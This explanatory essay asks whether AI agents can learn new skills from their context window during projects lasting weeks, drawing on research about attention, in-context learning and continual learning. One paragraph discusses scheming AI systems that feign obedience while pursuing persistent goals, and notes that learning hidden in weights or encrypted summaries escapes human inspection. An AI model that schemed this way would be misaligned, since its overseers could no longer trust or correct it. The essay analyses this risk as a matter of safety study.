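# Can in-context learning supply new skills during weeks-long AI projects?

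## The problem: an obstacle that calls for a skill the agent lacks

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it run code, open files, search the web and work through many steps without someone directing each one. Researchers call lasting improvement from experience while such a system is in use continual learning. People learn this way all their lives, but language models mostly do not, at least not inside the network itself, because developers leave a model unchanged after releasing it. An agent can still learn from the text it is working on and from notes it wrote earlier, though researchers disagree about how much it can learn this way.

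The disagreement has become practical because agent projects have become long. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) lists rewriting a numerical solver and modernising old Fortran programs among the jobs that might run for days or weeks. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to write a program that simulates hot plasma in a fusion device. The agent plans to use a standard method for stepping the equations forward in time, and for two weeks the work goes well. In the third week, its tests show that the method fails under the conditions the laboratory cares about, whatever the settings. A replacement exists, but it relies on a branch of mathematics that a small group developed after the model's training ended. The agent can download the four papers on it, but there is no textbook or published code. Can the agent learn the new mathematics well enough to redesign the program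 and then build on it for several more weeks?

The plasma project is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a project in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a cosmological solver, a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The work took a few days, and the solver's results came within one percent of those from an established program. One file held the plan and the accuracy target. Another served as a lab notebook, listing failed approaches and why they failed so that later sessions would not repeat them. A sample entry records that the equation solver Tsit5 failed because the system was too stiff (some quantities change far faster than others, which forces ordinary methods to take tiny steps), so the agent switched to Kvaerno5.

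That entry records an obstacle and a way around it. But both solvers are long-published methods that were almost certainly in a 2026 model's training data. The agent had to find out that this system was stiff, but it already knew what stiffness is. The plasma agent can record its obstacle, but it has no solution to record.

### What the agent keeps and what it loses

A neural network is made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network responds usefully to its input. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a leading model's weights are frozen once the developer deploys it, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change them.

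The context window is the text a model can read at once. For an agent, it holds the instructions, the files it has opened, the output of its programs and its own earlier reasoning. According to Transformer, the window of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, holds about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels. In-context learning is the change in a model's behaviour caused by the text in its window, and this change can be large even though the model's weights stay fixed.

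Long projects still outgrow the context window. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company's engineers as saying that most complex projects do not fit in one window and that each new session starts with no memory of the last. The harness, which is the program around the model that runs its actions, fills its context window and keeps its files, has to bridge this gap. The harnesses Anthropic has described for long coding jobs split the work into pieces and pass context from one session to the next in structured files. Such files are one form of external memory, which consists of notes, records or skill files (written instructions for a certain kind of task) that stay outside the model until the harness reads them back into the window.

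Compaction is the other common way to extend work past the context limit. When a session nears that limit, the system replaces the older part of the history with a summary and continues. Anthropic's *Compaction* recommends this as the standard way to manage long agent work. OpenAI offers a version in which the summary is encrypted and not meant for people to read.

When the plasma agent's session ends on a Thursday night, its weights are the same as they were on Monday. The program it wrote and the notebook are still on disk. Anything it worked out about the four papers but didn't write down is lost, except for what a summary happened to include. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the context window and the weights as two disconnected memories, with no route from the first to the second.

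### New information and new skill

Much of what an agent lacks on a given day is information, meaning facts it can use with concepts and procedures it already has. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives a small example. The model was told that "screeg", an invented verb, means to swing a sword at something, and was asked to use it in a sentence. GPT-3 wrote one with the past tense "screeghed", which was a little awkward but usable. It could already form past tenses and describe toy sword fights, and lacked only the word. In the plasma project, a message from the laboratory that one sensor reads two percent too high would be the same sort of information, because the agent already has the concept of calibration.

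A new skill is an ability that requires concepts or procedures the model did not learn in training, and that later work can build on. The mathematics the plasma agent lacks is one example. Programming would be another for a model trained only on text written before computers existed. *Introducing talkie* describes such a model, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on text from before 1931.

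Building on what one has learned is the harder half of that definition. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who, after learning hundreds of concepts, learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. According to the essay, current language models are weakest at this cumulative kind of learning. The plasma agent could get through an afternoon by copying a formula from the second of the four papers, but the project needs it to notice, two weeks later, that a change to the device's geometry breaks an assumption behind the formula, and to work out what to do instead.

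The difference between information and skill is one of degree, as the 1930 model shows. Its makers put a few example Python functions in the context window, then tested it on problems from a standard programming test, with a hundred tries at each. It solved some of them. In one, the model was shown a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It returned nearly the same line of code with a plus sign changed to a minus. It is unclear whether this counts as programming, since very little of the answer had to be new. Part of it copied the example, and part used the idea of undoing a cipher, which was familiar long before 1931.

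The plasma papers may likewise be mostly known mathematics under new names, in which case the agent lacks information rather than a skill. Or they may use mathematical objects unlike anything in the model's training data. Neither the agent nor the laboratory can tell which from the abstracts. A practical test is to put the papers in the context window and give the frozen model problems that the papers do not solve. The better it does, the less new skill it needed.

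### Notation and the definition of continual learning

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents through sequences of professional assignments, supplies a notation that covers all the ways of learning at issue. In slightly simplified form:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and s for what the system keeps outside them. The experience e is whatever the system can learn from, such as tool calls and their results, test failures, documents or a supervisor's corrections. The update rule U takes the old θ and s, along with e, and returns a new θ and s. With frozen weights, the rule reduces to U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), where s′ is the new s.

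The benchmark reserves s for state that persists between interactions. If s also includes the text currently in the context window, then in-context learning and external memory change only s, while weight learning changes θ. An adapter is a small set of added weights that engineers can train or remove while the main model stays fixed. It belongs with θ, and *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) places it there too.

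An agent's behaviour can change while its parameters θ stay fixed. *Memento-Skills* (2026) presents an agent that fetches a relevant skill file, carries out the task with a frozen model and then rewrites the file based on the result. The same model acts differently when given a different file, but every such change has to reach the model through its input.

Only some changes to s or θ count as continual learning. The usual definitions reduce to three criteria, which a system can meet to varying degrees.

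To count as learning, the change has to persist. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses persistence to distinguish learning from extra computation. A system that samples many answers and keeps the best may do better on that question, but the system is unchanged afterwards. Test-time training, which updates weights during use on data from the task at hand, qualifies only if the system retains the update. For the plasma agent, the change has to last only until the project ends, so a context window that held six weeks of work in usable form would be enough.

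The agent has to learn sample-efficiently, meaning from little experience. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, but the plasma agent has four papers and perhaps a few dozen informative test runs.

New learning also must not destroy old learning. Work on neural networks in 1989 showed that training on a second task could overwrite what a network had learned from the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This is mainly a risk when changing θ. Adding a file to s doesn't change the weights, though the agent can still lose what it worked out last week if it's summarized poorly.

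### Why the answer matters for an agent's goals

How agents learn on long projects may also affect what they come to want. A task goal comes from an instruction and ends or changes with it. A persistent goal carries over across tasks and resets, whatever the current instruction says, and arguments about scheming AI (systems that feign obedience while working towards their own ends) usually assume goals of this kind. If hard obstacles force an agent to keep learning, the process that gives it new skills may also form such goals or fix them in place. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the possibility that jobs lasting weeks will add pressure towards reasoning that chooses each action for its long-term results, and Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has argued that repeatedly overcoming obstacles to reach a result is already a form of wanting it. Where the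 learning is stored also matters, because people can read, edit or delete a notebook, though not an encrypted summary, and they have no comparably simple way to inspect a change spread over billions of weights. If notes turn out to be enough for the plasma project, the laboratory can check the same files for new skills and new goals.

### Three positions

Some researchers expect context and notes to be enough. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that models will keep getting better at using long windows and their own documentation, and that this alone will make a mundane kind of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It also reports failures, such as the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 repeatedly bringing up an irrelevant note about apples, which Claude ignored. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, goes further and argues that scaled-up versions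 of present systems will become indistinguishable from human learners. On this view, the plasma agent would read the papers, work through exercises it made itself, write up what it had understood and be using the new method within days.

Others hold that weight updates are needed. *Position* (2026), which favours modular memory, argues that a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental shifts in its data, and that models should combine learning in context with learning in weights. Steven Byrnes claims in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that real understanding has to be in the weights. Xu, Dai and Zhang compare external memory to a diary, which helps only when its owner thinks to consult it, whereas a learned lesson is available everywhere. They still call retrieval the right choice for products on the market, and they support their case for changing θ with a theorem that holds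 only under a certain condition.

Take a field with k basic concepts, in which the work consists of combining them two at a time. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. An agent with frozen weights has stored worked examples for n of them, and gets those right. On the remaining pairs it must reason from the examples in its window, and there its accuracy is at most α. Its overall accuracy is then no more than n/N + (1 − n/N)α. To reach a target accuracy t above α it needs

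n ≥ N(t − α)/(1 − α)

stored examples. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, and if α is 0.5 and the target 0.9, the agent needs 3,960 examples, or four-fifths of everything there is to know. A learner that changes its weights can manage with far fewer if the rule for combining concepts is simple, because the number it needs depends on the complexity of the rule and not on the count of pairs.

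The argument depends almost entirely on α. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound disappears if a frozen model that has read the four papers can already handle nine new combinations in ten. A well-written rule in the notebook could raise α as much as any number of examples. The comparison also favors the updated learner by assuming that its range of possible rules includes the right one and that its training method finds it. Xu and colleagues have not run the experiment with a leading model and equal computing budgets, but they say it would count against their argument if a frozen system consistently matched an updated one on new combinations, given the same experience and resources.

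A third group thinks that the need for training depends on the kind of obstacle. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) separates change in space, where a model meets a new domain, from change over time, where the task stays the same but the facts change or the agent's own actions alter its surroundings. It compares eight methods, some of which edit prompts and some of which change weights, on one small model, Qwen3-8B, and no method was best on every kind of change. However, the domains tested were tool use, finance and biology, which all appear in a modern model's training, so they were less new to the model than the plasma agent's mathematics. On this view, nobody can predict whether the plasma project will need training until someone has looked at the papers. If the papers recombine familiar ideas, notes should be enough for the agent; otherwise, the laboratory may have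 to train the model before the work can continue.

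## How a model learns from its context without changing its weights

A language model given the text "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was" will probably continue with "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a prompt like this to illustrate in-context learning. Without the two examples, the model might just as well continue with "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw". The examples change the model's answer without changing its weights. They do this through attention, the part of the network that lets one piece of text affect how the model processes another.

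### What happens inside the network

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and then a feedforward network transforms each vector separately.

To compute attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a key, a value and a query. The key works like a label, and the value holds the information that can be passed to other tokens. To process the final "was" in the prompt, the layer compares that token's query q with the key k of each token up to that point, which gives each a score of q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each of these vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the layer adds up the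 values in those proportions. With two tokens whose scores are 2 and 0, the shares are e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first token's value.

The model computes a key and a value in every layer for each of the words "German" and "Indian" in the prompt. Attention at the final "was" mixes in some of the information from those values, which makes a nationality more likely as the next word. The fact that Curie was Polish still comes from the weights.

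The model stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) describes this store as the model's working memory. When the plasma agent reads its four papers, whatever the model takes from them goes into this store. But the frozen matrices compute every entry, so the papers can add only the kinds of entries that those matrices can produce.

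Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of this limit by training a small set of extra keys and values directly, keeping the rest of the network frozen. On school mathematics problems, LLaMA-2, an older model, scored 44.8 percentage points higher with the trained entries than with the best set of worked examples in its context window, and used 90 percent less computation to answer. The frozen network could evidently do much more than it did with ordinary text. However, the extra entries are effectively an adapter, since someone has to train them, so the result doesn't show that the model could have done as well by reading alone.

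### Context as a temporary change of weights

Text in the context window can have exactly the same effect on a layer's output as a change to the layer's weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove this with short algebra in *Learning without training*.

Take one token in one layer. Let A be the output of attention for that token when the examples are absent, and A + dA the output when they are present. The feedforward network begins by multiplying this output by a weight matrix W, so with the examples the result is W(A + dA). The question is whether some altered matrix W + dW would give the same result from A alone:

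(W + dW)A = W(A + dA)

Subtracting WA from both sides leaves (dW)A = W dA. This equation has a simple solution:

dW = (W dA)Aᵀ / |A|²

Multiplying the right-hand side by A gives W dA, as required, because AᵀA = |A|². The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, so dW has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. Dherin and colleagues show that, of all the changes that work, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It also doesn't change the effect of W on any vector perpendicular to A.

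For example, let W be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and let A = (1, 0) and dA = (0, 1). Then W dA = (0, 1) and |A|² = 1, so dW has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The altered matrix W + dW has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying A by this matrix gives (1, 1), the same result as multiplying A + dA by W.

Real transformers also carry each vector around the attention step and rescale it, which complicates the formula. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) showed that the result still holds with these additions, at every layer and every position in the text, if a second set of parameters (the biases) changes too. Dherin and colleagues found that the two ways of computing the output differed by about one millionth in a ten-layer transformer.

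The change dW depends on A, and so on the token the model is processing. Suppose a second token has A = (0, 1) and the same context shifts it by dA = (1, 0). The matrix from the first example has no effect on this token, and the correct dW has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Adding the two matrices gives one that works for both tokens. But a 2-by-2 matrix is fully determined by its effect on two such vectors, so the sum will usually be wrong for a third token. Dherin and colleagues looked for the best single compromise, which they call a thought patch, in a one-layer model trained on simple regression problems. When they fitted the patch to as many as 100 sample tokens, it also worked well on tokens outside the sample.

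The change also lasts only while the text is in the window. Once the harness removes the plasma papers, dA and dW are both zero. The computer runs attention in the ordinary way and never calculates dW. The algebra describes a different computation with the same result.

This answers one objection to in-context learning, that a system with fixed weights by definition cannot learn. It does not show that the system learns anything useful, because the equation holds for any text, including gibberish, and even for an untrained network with random weights. The plasma agent learns the new mathematics only if the shifts its attention layers produce from those papers lead to correct answers.

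### Two accounts of what the model learns

One account is that the network trains a small model of its own on the examples in its context. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the error on some examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that attention can carry out the same calculation while the network's own weights stay fixed.

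Suppose the context holds N pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to find a number w such that y = wx. Start with w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error. With a step size of η, this gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new x is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

Each term multiplies a value yᵢ by the match between a key xᵢ and the query x. This is attention without the softmax, which von Oswald and colleagues omit from their main construction. If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η is 0.4, one step gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6. Attention produces the same prediction without computing w. The query 3 has scores of 3 and 6 with the two keys. Weighting the values 2 and 4 by those scores and adding the results gives 30, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 6.

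One layer can do one step, and K layers can do K steps. This shows only what attention could do, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single layer on random regression problems, each with ten inputs and ten examples. Its weights ended up closely matching their construction. They expected this to explain only a limited part of what happens in full transformers. Dherin and colleagues have since found that, in a transformer trained on regression, the implied change dW pointed in much the same direction as the change from actually training the weights on the same examples.

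The other account is Bayesian, and Xie and colleagues set it out in detail. To predict text well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. Biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The examples in a prompt are evidence about which of these learned patterns, or concepts, applies:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

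The sum runs over all the concepts the model has learned. If the right concept and its closest rival start out equally probable, and each example is four times as likely under the right one, then after five examples the right concept is 4⁵, or 1,024, times as probable as its rival. The prompt selects a concept the model has already learned. Xie and colleagues' proof has to assume that the right concept belongs to the family behind the training text, because a concept that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains.

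The accounts therefore differ about a task unlike anything in training. If the network runs gradient descent, it should be able to fit the new task, provided the examples contain enough information and the small model inside has the right form. If it only selects among patterns it has already learned, it will use whichever fits best. A middle possibility is that it combines those patterns, as the 1930 model may have done when it wrote its cipher decoder.

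In practice the difference is less sharp. A Bayesian learner whose concepts include every straight line can handle a slope it has never seen, and a gradient-descent learner that fits only straight lines will fail on a curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that many functions can fit any finite set of examples equally well and still give different results for the next case. Every learner needs assumptions that favour some functions over others, and a frozen model's assumptions come from its training. Experiments can measure how far those assumptions extend beyond the tasks the model trained on.

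### Tests on tasks absent from training

Such experiments are hard to run on a model trained on much of the internet, because nobody can be sure what it hasn't seen. Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?*, avoided this problem by using a task they controlled completely. They trained a model with 580 million weights to compute z = ax + by, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 9. The prompt doesn't give a or b, so the model has to work out from the examples 132, 5532 → 5796 and 355, 22 → 732 that a = 2 and b = 1, then apply the rule to a new pair. They replaced every digit with an arbitrary symbol so that the model could not use arithmetic from its earlier training.

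Each of the 100 possible pairs of a and b counts as one task. Every test task had a = 5, but the training sets differed in where a 5 could appear.

| Tasks in training | Accuracy with two examples | Accuracy with four examples |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 pairs | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 90 pairs: a is never 5, b can be | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| 81 pairs: neither a nor b is ever 5 | 0.0% | 6.6% |

The middle row supports the idea that the model combines patterns it has learned. It had learned to multiply by five on one side of the sum and could often transfer that to the other side. The bottom row is evidence against gradient descent, at least in this model. A procedure that fits a and b to the examples would treat 5 like any other number, and 5 lay between values the model had trained on. The model seems to have learned a set of separate multipliers instead of a general way to find them.

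More varied training might have produced the general method. When Shinto and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, always leaving out a = 5 but keeping b = 5, accuracy on the test rose from 0.3 percent with 30 tasks to 56.9 percent with 56 and 82.5 percent with 90. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) also reports that a greater mix of training tasks helped models handle unseen tasks. Large language models train on far more than 90 kinds of task, so the near-zero score in the bottom row is a poor guide to how well they would perform.

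Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that training on sufficiently varied tasks can enable a model to solve tasks outside its training range. Their small transformers had to predict a number from ten inputs, each multiplied by a hidden coefficient. Each set of ten coefficients was a task, represented by a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, and each model trained only on points within a certain angle of one pole. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, models did well on the region they had trained on and worse elsewhere. Above it, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, up to 60 degrees from the nearest training task. Outside the training region, these transformers predicted better than an ideal Bayesian predictor limited to that region, so selecting among the training tasks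 cannot explain their performance.

This result is less dramatic than the angles suggest, because in ten dimensions a cap that reaches 120 degrees from the pole covers about 94 percent of the sphere. The models had therefore practised on nearly all the possible tasks before they could handle the rest. Training on half the sphere was not enough. All the tasks were also linear, and the new ones differed from the training tasks only in their coefficients.

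A test in mathematics comes closer to the plasma agent's problem. For *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on groups, which are sets of elements that combine according to a few fixed laws, as the rotations of a square do. The symbols changed meaning with every problem, so "g" could be a quarter turn in one and no turn at all in the next. The model saw some products and had to predict others. It was nearly perfect on the kinds of group it had trained on and also did well on groups it had never seen. The researchers looked inside one model and found that it copied products from the context, recognised the element that leaves others unchanged, and ruled out answers that the laws forbid.

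Those methods work in a new group because all groups obey the same laws. The models also did well on semigroups, which keep the associative law but need not have inverses. They did worse on quasigroups, which need not be associative, and failed on magmas, where any table of products is allowed. The failure on magmas is little evidence of a weakness in the models, since the known products in an arbitrary table give no basis for predicting a missing one.

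*Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) describes a similar result with images. A frozen transformer receives points from a shape and produces more points like them. After training on parts of a face such as the outline and the eyes, it could do the same task with a smiling mouth, a shape absent from training. These results suggest that the agent could handle plasma papers that introduce new objects obeying familiar laws, but it may have no method to apply if the laws themselves are new.

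In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested four large language models, including GPT-4o, on nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains a certain pattern or whether a list of moves solves a maze. Each model made 1.89 million predictions. Average accuracy peaked with 50 to 100 examples in the prompt, far more than the handful people usually associate with in-context learning. With enough examples, replacing the instructions with random words made little difference, so the models were working out the task mainly from the examples.

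The models' accuracy varied widely between tasks that theory treats as similar. A very simple kind of machine can do both pattern matching and maze checking, but the best average accuracy across the models was 94 percent on pattern matching and 63 percent on maze checking. The highest possible accuracy was 95 percent because de Wynter deliberately mislabelled one case in twenty. Accuracy also fell as the test cases grew less like the examples, most of all when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is real learning but not robust. The study left out models trained to reason at length before they answer. De Wynter expects these would do better but still struggle with complex tasks. Extra reasoning would help with one known limit, which is that a network of fixed depth can carry out only so many steps before it produces its next token.

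### Information the model has but cannot use

Shinto and colleagues also examined the internal state of the model that had failed. They trained a simple classifier to read a and b from that state, and with four examples in the prompt the classifier was right 99.3 percent of the time. The classifier was trained on labelled cases of every task, so its accuracy does not show that the model itself had the answer in a usable form. But the examples had changed the internal state in a distinct way for each task, including the tasks missing from the model's training, and the model could not use those differences to produce the right output.

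Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found the same gap in general-purpose language models. They placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and wrote out a random walk across it, one word per step. After enough steps, the model's internal vectors matched the grid's layout, with neighbouring words closer together. The model had learned this layout from the context, since it did not appear in the training data.

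Four open models with between 4 and 27 billion weights could use the map to continue the walk, and reliably named a valid next word when they had to do so immediately. They did worse when the walk came in a user's message and they had to answer in their own turn, only a few formatting tokens later, although the internal map was just as accurate. Lepori and colleagues then gave the models a small puzzle, which showed about ten pairs of words linked by a rule, such as "move two squares down", and asked them to apply the rule to a new word. The open models scored about 40 percent on the smaller grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some scored above 75 percent. The researchers call the maps largely inert, meaning that the information is present but the model can't use it for a different task.

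Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, could write out their reasoning before answering, and they did better. Some had partial success when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Newer models may well score differently, but the reason for the failure is more informative than the scores. The two Gemini models solved the puzzles almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so they could learn the rule from examples and apply it. They could not reliably get the layout from the walk into a form that the rule could use.

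The plasma papers presumably state their definitions openly, so learning from them resembles the easier condition. Learning from the agent's own test runs is closer to the harder condition. If the new method fails for certain device shapes, no paper will list them, and the agent will have to infer the pattern from scattered results and then use it in a different part of the program.

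## Can a model learn a new field from a textbook in its context?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that clear definitions in the context window would be enough for a model to learn a truly new subject. In a 2026 essay and the comments that followed, he imagines a language model trained on text that excludes linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that grew out of it. The model then gets several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and is asked to answer hard questions that the books do not answer, or to take the subject further. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, however long it reasoned. He thinks it would fail just as badly if the window also held the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped invent the subject in the nineteenth century.

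Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes described it. He based his prediction on an argument about how transformers compute. If he is right, the plasma agent could read its four papers a hundred times and still be unable to build on them.

### Concepts that build on one another

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without moving it off its line. A reader can use this definition only after learning how a matrix acts on a vector, which requires matrix multiplication. Most sentences in a linear algebra textbook connect one such term to another. Byrnes points out that if a reader knows neither term, the sentence is gibberish, and so are the surrounding sentences that might have explained it.

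Byrnes gives the example of a Stone Age man called Grog, who has a database of facts from a thousand modern textbooks and orders to design a cheaper laser rangefinder. Grog looks up the safe energy for a laser pulse in a safety manual, but he doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a nanosecond is. He would need years of study before he could use the database. A modern engineer finds the same manual useful because she has already done the studying. Language models have been trained on almost every subject that people have written about, and Byrnes thinks this hides how badly they would do in a subject missing from their training.

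After a few weeks with a textbook, a person understands a sentence on page 40 that meant nothing to her at first, and she uses it to understand page 60. A model's weights do not change as it reads, and the keys and values it has stored come from pages it did not understand.

### How many steps fit into one token

Byrnes's argument depends on serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. A model produces each token with one forward pass through its layers. In each layer, a token's vector can draw on what the layer below computed for that token and all earlier ones. The serial depth of a forward pass is therefore proportional to the number of layers. A longer text in the context window gives each layer more to process in parallel but doesn't increase the serial depth.

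Results cannot move to earlier layers within a pass either. What layer 7 computes at one token is available to layer 8 at later tokens, but never to layer 4. To take invented numbers, if a model has 60 layers and needs ten of them to form a usable idea of a new concept from the concepts directly beneath it, it can form six levels of new concepts in one pass. If eigenvectors are eight levels above anything the model learned in training, it cannot form a usable idea of them in a single pass. Any fixed number of layers implies some limit of this kind.

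The same limit applies if the network learns by gradient descent. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer carries out one step, so 60 layers could do about 60 steps. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. But AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, changed over about a million games, and people take decades to become experts. Byrnes argues that a frozen network cannot reproduce learning of that length in its temporary internal states. The equivalence between context and a temporary weight change does not remove this limit, because the change in each layer depends only on what the layers below have computed.

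### Whether written reasoning removes the limit

One commenter agreed that the models of the time would fail the linear algebra test but denied that all such models must. A model that writes out its reasoning can use many passes, because the last layer's result determines the next token, which then goes back in at the first layer. With L layers and T tokens of reasoning, the longest chain can therefore grow to about T × L steps, or 600,000 for 60 layers and 10,000 tokens.

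The commenter also suggested how such a chain could carry a new concept. After working through a chapter, the model writes a short explanation of what a matrix does, in terms it already knows. If the explanation is simple enough for the early layers to interpret, the keys and values they store at its final full stop may hold a compact representation of the concept and so serve in place of updated weights. Later tokens can look it up from their own early layers, which leaves most of the network free to work on the next concept.

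Training on ordinary text pushes a model somewhat toward forming such representations, because documents often define a term and then use it. The commenter thought reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, could teach the rest. A model might learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers, to try several in case one fails, and to detect when it has failed to understand a passage. The commenter conceded that the models of the time were bad at this, and that reinforcement learning would teach it inefficiently.

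Byrnes replied that anything the model writes only makes the textbook longer, and the next forward pass still has to make sense of it all with the same number of layers. The textbooks presumably already explained plainly what a matrix does. Byrnes does not believe that any text, whoever writes it, could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra. A student's notes help her because her brain has changed since she opened the book. If she could send them back to herself on the first day, she would still need weeks of study.

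Written tokens also carry little information from one pass to the next. Another participant pointed out that the network has to compress the result of each pass into one token, which then re-enters the first layer as that token's fixed starting vector. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most 17 bits, while the vector behind it may contain thousands of numbers. The network keeps information from that vector, but only its higher layers can access it. The first commenter accepted this description but thought models might get by anyway.

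Byrnes is right about the depth of a single pass, but his conclusion also requires that a model understand the field within one pass before it can produce a useful token. Multiplying two large matrices takes thousands of small sums, and a model can do each one by looking at a written rule and the last line of its working. It can continue like this for a thousand pages despite the limit on layers. Byrnes grants that a model could in principle carry out any computation this way without understanding it, but he considers that an unrealistic way to do mathematics. He has a point, because someone extending a theory must also see which of a hundred possible next steps is promising. Whether a model could do that from a quick reading of good notes depends on how far the field can be compressed into explanations that a network can absorb in a few layers, and only experiments can settle that.

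As a fallback, the commenter argued that the dispute may not matter much for AI research. That work draws on statistics, computer science and other subjects that models learned thoroughly in training, and the commenter thought it could progress a lot without another subject as deep as linear algebra. The same could be true of the plasma project. A branch of mathematics that a small group developed in a few years probably rests on older mathematics that the model knows. If the papers add three levels to it, the new concepts use half the layers of the imaginary 60-layer network and stay below the ceiling. A paper with fifty independent new concepts could be easier than one with eight that depend on one another.

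Byrnes offers some indirect evidence for his view. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which would make sense if models could use concepts fluently only after training on them. People doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas, and models are more likely to fail in private codebases full of conventions that appear nowhere on the internet. Byrnes also thinks mathematicians agree that models have not produced useful new concepts, although they have solved open problems. These observations fit his argument, but they would also fit a model that can learn from its context but does so carelessly.

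Success at ordinary work doesn't count against Byrnes's claim either. Another commenter pointed out that models can do software jobs that take a person eight hours, and that these jobs involve some learning because the worker has to find their way around an unfamiliar program. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those jobs without learning anything, just by recombining familiar ideas. A proper test of his claim needs a model whose training data didn't include the subject at all.

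### A model from 1930 and modern programming

The model talkie, trained on text from before 1931, comes close to meeting that condition. It lacks programming, and its makers, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, gave it example programs but no textbook. *Introducing talkie* reports that every correct program from their 1930 models was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples, such as the cipher decoder with its altered sign. Models with the same architecture trained on web text, which includes a lot of code, did far better, though the 1930 models improved slowly but steadily with more training.

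This is roughly what Byrnes would predict, but a stronger model might have failed less badly. The model, talkie, is small, and in the published example it completes the program at once, without first working anything out in writing. Its training text was also poor, because machines had transcribed it from scanned pages. *Introducing talkie* reports that, with equal computation, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions reaches only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raises that to 70 percent. Some of talkie's trouble with Python may therefore come from its general weakness as a model.

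The filter on the training text must also have missed some later documents, because the model knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. This leakage cannot explain the poor result, since any leaked documents about computing would have made the test easier.

A developer with the username ricdomolm changed the weights of the same base model by training it on records of AI agents working through software problems step by step. Featherless' *ricdomolm/talkie-1930-coder* (2026), a page on a model-hosting service, reports that the resulting model scored 4.48 percent on a variant of SWE-bench, a test in which an agent has to fix real problems in existing software. Featherless' *ricdomolm/talkie-web-coder* (2026) reports that the model's twin, which was first trained on web text, scored 5.75 percent after training on 100,000 records.

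The margins of error on these scores are 0.69 and 1.04 percentage points, so the two ranges overlap. The twin had presumably seen code in its original training, and that head start made little measurable difference once both models had studied the same kind of records. But both models failed about 19 tasks in 20, and a test this hard for them might not reveal even a large difference in ability.

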